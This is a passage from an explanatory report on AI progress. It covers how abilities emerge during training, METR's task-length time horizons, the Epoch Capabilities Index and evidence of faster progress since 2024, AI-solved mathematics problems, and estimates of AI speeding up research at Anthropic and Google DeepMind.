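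All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million could complete the repeated string by the end of training, but some smaller models never could. Models of the same size gained the ability at very different times, and larger models gained it earlier on average. Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. This probability is a continuous metric on a single token, so errors multiplying over a long answer cannot explain the jump.

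Attention patterns changed at the same time. Some heads that had attended almost evenly to all earlier tokens began to pick out particular ones, as induction heads do. To test whether this caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful copy of a model with the copy saved just before it:

1. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded each head's attention pattern.
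2. They ran it through the earlier copy, forced one head to use the later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They did this for every head.
3. They selected up to 16 heads with the largest effects and forced all of their patterns on the earlier copy together.

The earlier copy then recovered most of the difference in performance, although its other weights were unchanged. No single head was enough, because completing the string takes a combination of two heads, like the pair Olsson and colleagues had described.

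This is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. But the earlier copy was usually only 1,000 training steps behind, so it may already have learned everything else the task needs. The test therefore shows that attention was the last missing piece, but it is weaker evidence about what happened during the rest of the plateau. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to show the result. When they compared different prompts for the same copying task, the important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would, but the jumps came at different steps. A benchmark that averages many such prompts could therefore improve smoothly.

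### The sparse linear map

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that does. The model sees 16 random bits, x, and has to produce 16 more:

y = Ax mod 2

A is a fixed table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row, so each row is a separate parity puzzle of the kind Barak and colleagues had studied. If a row selects positions 2, 5 and 11, and the input has 1, 0 and 1 there, the sum is 2, which is even, so the output bit is 0. The model has to find the three positions for every row.

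A one-layer transformer learned this through plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, and each drop came when it learned one row. In the drop examined most closely, two attention heads shifted from spreading their attention nearly evenly to focusing on the row's three positions. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random seed, much as the quantization model would suggest for separate units of knowledge.

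Almost all the difficulty was in finding the relevant positions. When the researchers added a multiple of A to the attention scores, so that every output gave more weight to the right inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant positions per row, an ordinary model made hardly any progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the added term finished in under 1,000.

Patterns of medium sparsity were the hardest to learn. With 32 input bits, models almost always failed to learn the pattern within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them. This may be because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 positions out of 32, but only 32 ways to choose one and one way to choose them all. As in the earlier parity puzzles, a nearly correct choice gives no better answers than a wrong one.

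In a second task, the pattern was always a few neighbouring cells, and lengthening the input was enough to lengthen the plateau. Adding attention heads improved learning on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a pattern separately, which would help explain why larger models find patterns sooner.

### Why attention is slow to start

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated the length of the plateau for a simplified model. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the right output depends only on the last token. The model at first spreads its attention evenly, so the last token gets a share of only 1/T and the others largely drown it out. Let w measure how well the model has learned what to do with the last token, and a how far that token's attention score exceeds the others.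 Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

Under the second equation, attention starts to grow only after w has grown a little. Each quantity then speeds up the growth of the other, and the loss eventually drops sharply. In the simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d, so doubling the sequence length doubled the plateau. In a standard two-layer transformer, doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 74% longer. Repeating the relevant token within the sequence shortened the plateau.

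Models still learn during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, and tracked the share of attention that went to the right positions. The share rose gradually to about 80%, and much of the rise came while the loss was barely moving. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing that attention lengthened it. Starting the model with its final attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting it with the final version of its other layers did not.

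### What is left of the two earlier positions

The metric argument explains GPT-3's arithmetic well, where partial credit revealed gradual progress in the same answers. It cannot explain a jump in the probability of a single token, or clusters in the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues were still right to look for something smooth behind a jump. In these experiments it was often the chance that a run succeeds, or the share of attention on the right tokens. Neither helps forecasters much yet, because estimating the first takes dozens of runs at each size and measuring the second requires knowing the right pattern in advance. A company that trains its largest model only once could not tell whether that run would gain an ability, even if it knew that 60% of such runs would.

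Wei and colleagues were right that one model can have an ability that a slightly smaller one entirely lacks. But their charts had only one training run at each size, so the size at which a jump appeared may have been partly due to chance. Some smaller models might have succeeded with a different random seed.

Luck has less influence on the order in which abilities appear. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks, such as copying, translating a word or doing both in sequence, in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They ranked the tasks by when each model first reached 80% accuracy, scored by exact match. The models' rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs, even when their training data differed. A developer might therefore learn from one run which simple skill to expect next, though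 not exactly when. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers measured progress relative to each model's best score.

It is mostly unknown whether the results from small models hold for large ones. Baherwani and colleagues note that their language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that the abilities were elementary. The best evidence from a larger model comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested copies of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 saved at different points in training. One prompt lists solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asks for a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The model can either calculate or continue the pattern. It was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings appeared on other tasks, and also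 when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.

OLMo3 could do the sums throughout training, and its scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable. The abrupt change was in which of two habits the model followed when a prompt put them in conflict. Wen and colleagues suggest that the two habits compete for limited capacity and that the most recent training data determines which one the model follows. Baherwani and colleagues had seen no such reversals on their simpler prompts. On prompts that create this conflict, a test of the finished model alone could give 0% or 80%, depending on when the developer stopped training.

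## 2024 to 2026: whether progress at the frontier has sped up

A single benchmark is a poor measure of whether the field as a whole has sped up, because the best models often go from near 0% to near 100% on it within a few years. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead estimates how long a task a model can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score.

### Task length as a measure

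A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from three collections. The first has 66 short tasks from everyday software work. The second, HCAST, covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The third, RE-Bench, has open-ended research problems that take an expert about eight hours. A program can score the results.

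METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For 29% of the tasks in the current set it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

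Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was about one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50% success, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

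The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

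From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. The original finding was therefore fast exponential growth with no clear change in rate.

### A faster doubling, and a shortage of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, then re-estimated the doubling time.

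| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, which is consistent with a speed-up. The difference between the sets shows how much the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

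The newest models have the least certain horizons.

| Model | Released | Horizon, new tasks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
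| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In mid-January, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Only weeks later, the model in the last row came within a factor of two of that, as Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the low end of that model's interval is no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier.

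METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of these. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

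METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

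METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR also evaluates some models without estimating a time horizon. For example, it called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

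### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score, much as chess players have a rating. Epoch AI assumes that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and that a model with capability C gets a score of about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 would score 88%, 98% and 99.8% on the easy benchmark, and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. As models improve over this range, the easy benchmark becomes less useful for telling them apart and the hard one becomes more useful.

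Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using data from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took tests from both groups. By convention, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI acknowledges that one number oversimplifies what models can do, and that developers can train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it better in general.

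### A breakpoint in 2024

Using data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI picked out the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best fit placed it on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them on two criteria that penalize extra parameters, and the bent line still scored better. It also scored better in most of 2,000 artificial datasets made by drawing models at random from the real one, about 90% of them on one criterion and 80% on the other. The date and size of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The same method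 applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

April 2024 would be early for a change caused by reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, until that September. The date may be early because the fit required the lines to meet. A fit that can't include a jump has to start the faster growth too soon to make up the difference. In a later analysis of data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted reasoning models and other models separately. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 at 137.3 points and rises by about 14 a year, while the line for other models was then at 132.6 and rising by about 6 a year. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024, when no reasoning model existed.

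### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares more curve shapes and more measures. It fits eight curves of score (y) against time (t) to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code.

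| Curve | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant rate |
| Reasoning split | a separate line for each group | possible jump and new rate |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | possible new rate, no jump |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rate rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rate rises as a power of time |
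| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rate rises exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at time t₀ |

The comparison uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line already means that task length grows exponentially. The exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

The researchers tested each curve on models it had not seen:

1. They fitted the curves to the earliest data, at first only four or five points.
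2. They measured how far each curve missed the later models, using errors over the next six months as the main test.
3. They added the next point, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison.
4. They dropped small parts of the data to see whether a different curve would then have won.

On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line from 2023. Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across the three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. This method had a slight advantage over forecasters in early 2024, because the researchers knew that a second group of models would appear.

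The jump in September 2024, measured as the gap between the lines, was 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate of about 6 points a year. In its study of past technologies, AI Impacts looked for jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, so the arrival of reasoning models was minor by that standard. The faster rate matters more in the long run. After two years, it has added about 16 points more than the old rate would have, which is more than three times the size of the jump.

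"Reasoning" is partly a label for several changes that developers made within a few months of one another. They increased reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and trained models to write out intermediate steps. The trend cannot show which change mattered most.

The data also could not establish the shape of the new trend. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures. If the rate after September 2024 had risen smoothly from 12 to 16 points a year over 21 months, instead of staying at 14, the two paths would never have been more than 0.9 points apart. The uncertainty in a single model's score is typically two or three points either way. If both patterns continued for another 21 months, the paths would end up seven points apart, or half a year of progress at the current rate.

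On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could have gone unnoticed.

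### An S-curve and the models that followed

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth may already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last released on 19 November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, was 6 June 2025. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

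The comparison of errors is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve to minimize the error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so even a tenfold error on it adds almost nothing to the total error in minutes. The S-curve therefore mainly describes the last few models.

The logistic curve's ceiling gives a clearer test, since it is twice the curve's height at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

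In December 2025, several weeks before the preprint, METR published an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the preprint left out. The estimate's interval included the S-curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes, so this result alone did not rule out the curve. Opus 4.6 came out on the day the preprint is dated. METR's new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 720 minutes, and even the low end of its interval, about 320, is above the adjusted ceiling, so the single S-curve failed almost as soon as it appeared.

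Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each factor follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for the reasoning term. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. It was also too low. Doubling every seven months from the last model in the data, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, gives about six hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about twelve hours in February.

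The idea behind it is more persuasive than the numbers. Astral Codex Ten gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved quickly and then reached their limits, and the record rose as one replaced another. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to develop the next technology. Progress in AI could end the same way, but the airspeed record can't be used to predict when.

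Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for k technologies whose S-curves have inflection points a time α apart. Between the first and the last, their product grows roughly as

exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

where x is time. The percentage growth rate is then about k − x/α, which falls steadily as one technology after another matures. Measured growth did the opposite after 2024. The fitted version can allow for that because reasoning enters only when the first reasoning models do, but each further breakthrough would have to go into the formula by hand. Ge and colleagues offer their curves as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a firm forecast, and leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come.

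METR does not fit an S-curve to its time horizons, partly because small changes in early data can greatly change the projected ceiling, as the 200-minute estimate illustrates.

### Whether the axis creates the bend

Every claim that progress has sped up assumes that equal distances on a graph's vertical axis represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that any measure of AI capability has this property. A difference of one degree Celsius is the same anywhere on the temperature scale, but a difference of one point on a benchmark or index may not be. Stretching the top of a scale keeps the models in the same order but can turn a straight line into one that curves upward.

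Nguyen and Fithian show that the problem affects time horizons. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

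This could account for some of the measured speed-up, because the best models crossed much of the easy range in 2024. On METR's original estimates, the longest horizon rose from about 9 minutes in April to 30 minutes in October. But growth was also fast above 30 minutes. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is 24 times as long and came 15 months later, so the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. At the low end of the interval, 5.3 hours, it doubled every four and a half months, still much faster than the original seven. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

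This objection applies less to the jump in the ECI than to the change of slope, because the jump shows up in the order of the models. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model released by then, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Stretching the scale could change the size of the gap but not which model ranks higher. It could also change how much the slope increased, so the claim that progress is "2.2 times as fast" means only that the ECI, as constructed, has risen that much faster.

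### Tasks that are easy to check

The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics. A program can grade code or a proof, so developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning and evaluators can use them to measure the result. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work whose quality is harder to verify.

Models do worse at some of that work. For METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, while horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,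 tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

These results concern the level of ability rather than its rate of growth. If the horizon for some kind of office work is 50 times shorter than for software, and both double every four months, the office work follows the same curve about 23 months later. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains with very different horizons.

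In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that benchmark trends imply with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. For 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trends predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, but evidence of this kind could show that the speed-up is narrow. WeirdML V2 also suggests a narrow speed-up, even though programs score it automatically. Progress may have sped up only on the tasks that developers train for, which they often choose because the results are easy to check.

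### How long the boost can last

Another objection is that the faster progress is real but temporary. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase it very quickly. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and that ratio rises 25-fold a year, it reaches 100% after about 17 months. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the whole compute budget. On this argument, progress should fall back towards its old rate in 2026 or 2027.

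The ECI showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, half a point above the trend line for reasoning models. By 1 September the trend line had risen to about 165, and no later model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5. This isn't yet evidence of a change, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record began at about 162, and o1 had held the record for longer, from December 2024 to the end of March 2025.

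The boost has therefore lasted at least 21 months, a little longer than in the example above. A slowdown could still come, and it would be easy to miss at first for the same reason that the shape of the speed-up is hard to determine. Something else could also take over from reinforcement learning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one candidate, AI's contribution to its own development.

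### Famous problems in mathematics

The sharpest recent rise is in solved mathematical problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in early December, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year. Fewer than 32 were resolved between 1992 and 2025, an average of less than one a year. The annualized pace was therefore 16 times the record and more than 60 times the average.

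A count of solved problems is an all-or-nothing metric. Like marking a sum right or wrong, it gives no credit for partial progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million, and within a year other mathematicians had reduced that bound to 246. The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, remained unproved, so the count of solved problems did not change. AI could likewise have been getting closer to many proofs for years before it completed one.

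A simple model gives an idea of how much this could explain. Suppose that AI solves a problem as soon as its capability exceeds the problem's difficulty, that capability rises at a constant rate, and that the difficulties of the 100 problems follow a bell curve. Going from 4 solved problems to 36 then requires capability to rise from 1.75 to 0.36 standard deviations below the average difficulty. If that takes six months, capability rises by one standard deviation every 4.3 months, and AI gets through the middle two thirds of the problems in less than nine months. With task lengths doubling every four months, the hardest of those problems would need only four or five times as much human work as the easiest.

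That is hard to believe of problems from so many branches of mathematics. If the spread is three times as wide, the band covers a nearly 90-fold range of human work, which seems more reasonable. Steady progress would then solve about 6 more problems in six months. That is three times the old record pace with no acceleration in capability, but far short of 32. On these assumptions, counting only complete solutions explains some of the jump, but most of it has other causes.

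Faster progress is one possible explanation. Greater effort is another, because the model assumes that somebody tries every problem with every new system. If developers began to try their strongest systems on famous problems only in 2026, some of the 32 may have been solvable earlier. New systems are also released at intervals, so one release can bring several months of progress at once.

A preference for counterexamples does not seem to be the reason. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples might be an easy kind of result for a system that can search through many candidates, since a single one can settle a conjecture.

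A record of AI's partial results on the same 100 problems, such as better bounds, special cases and supporting lemmas, would help to separate these explanations. If such results had been accumulating since 2024, much of the jump would come from counting only full solutions. The closest available measure is Epoch AI's mathematics index, which uses questions with known answers. Progress on it sped up when reasoning models arrived, well over a year before AI began solving the famous problems in large numbers.

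## 2026: whether AI is speeding up AI research

The oldest argument for a hockey-stick curve is feedback growth, which depends on better AI speeding up the research that produces still better AI, as Good predicted in 1965. AI now does much of that work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That figure doesn't show how much this speeds up the arrival of better models, and developers' accounts of the speedup differ.

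### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied research inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, which METR did not try itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

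Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the choice of vertical axis matters here too.

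Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a lasting change in slope more plausible. It also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model.

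When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. The lower figure fits better with Epoch AI's public index, on which record scores stayed close to a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. A company that starts below such a line and catches up can double its own rate of improvement even if the best available models improve no faster than before.

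METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

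Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence behind the main conclusions, according to METR. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for the future than the factor of two, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

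### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

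Anthropic's position changed quickly. In April it described its speed-up as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, as Brinsa recounts, it publicly called the gain from AI significant but still short of a doubling. By late September, a system card listed a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. In early November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in a second amendment that it had.

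The last statement is a forecast. Anthropic said it was based on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

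Anthropic had been less sure in private than its August report suggested. Its private central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called exceeding 2 overall "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. These figures are so close to the threshold of 2 that small choices of method decide whether it has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

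### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

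A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means AI that helps to build its successors. His account sounds different from the October report but doesn't necessarily contradict it. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a large share of the progress while only keeping the pace from falling.

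The two companies use different indexes, so their trends can be compared only roughly. Google DeepMind's result is still a reason for caution about a popular statistic, the share of code written by AI, because a developer can hand most of its coding to AI without any visible change in how fast its models improve.

### How much faster researchers work

Staff surveys are easy to run, but their results are hard to trust. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that the company's staff survey was small, had coarse answer options and framed its questions poorly.

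Controlled experiments have become difficult too. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up by about as much. METR began a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new data had become unreliable by February 2026. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost the people whom AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure time properly when someone ran several AI agents at once.

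Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that a researcher's output is

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

where the exponent 0.5 is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. Changing how easily code can substitute for other work hardly affects this result.

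The quality of the code matters more. A rough estimate from METR's 2025 experiment is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If so, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a speed-up of between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write programs that add little and that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's own central guess is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

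### Cotra's calculation

Cotra instead takes METR's doubling as given and works backward to calculate how much AI must have sped up the researchers. The calculation has three steps, each with its own assumption.

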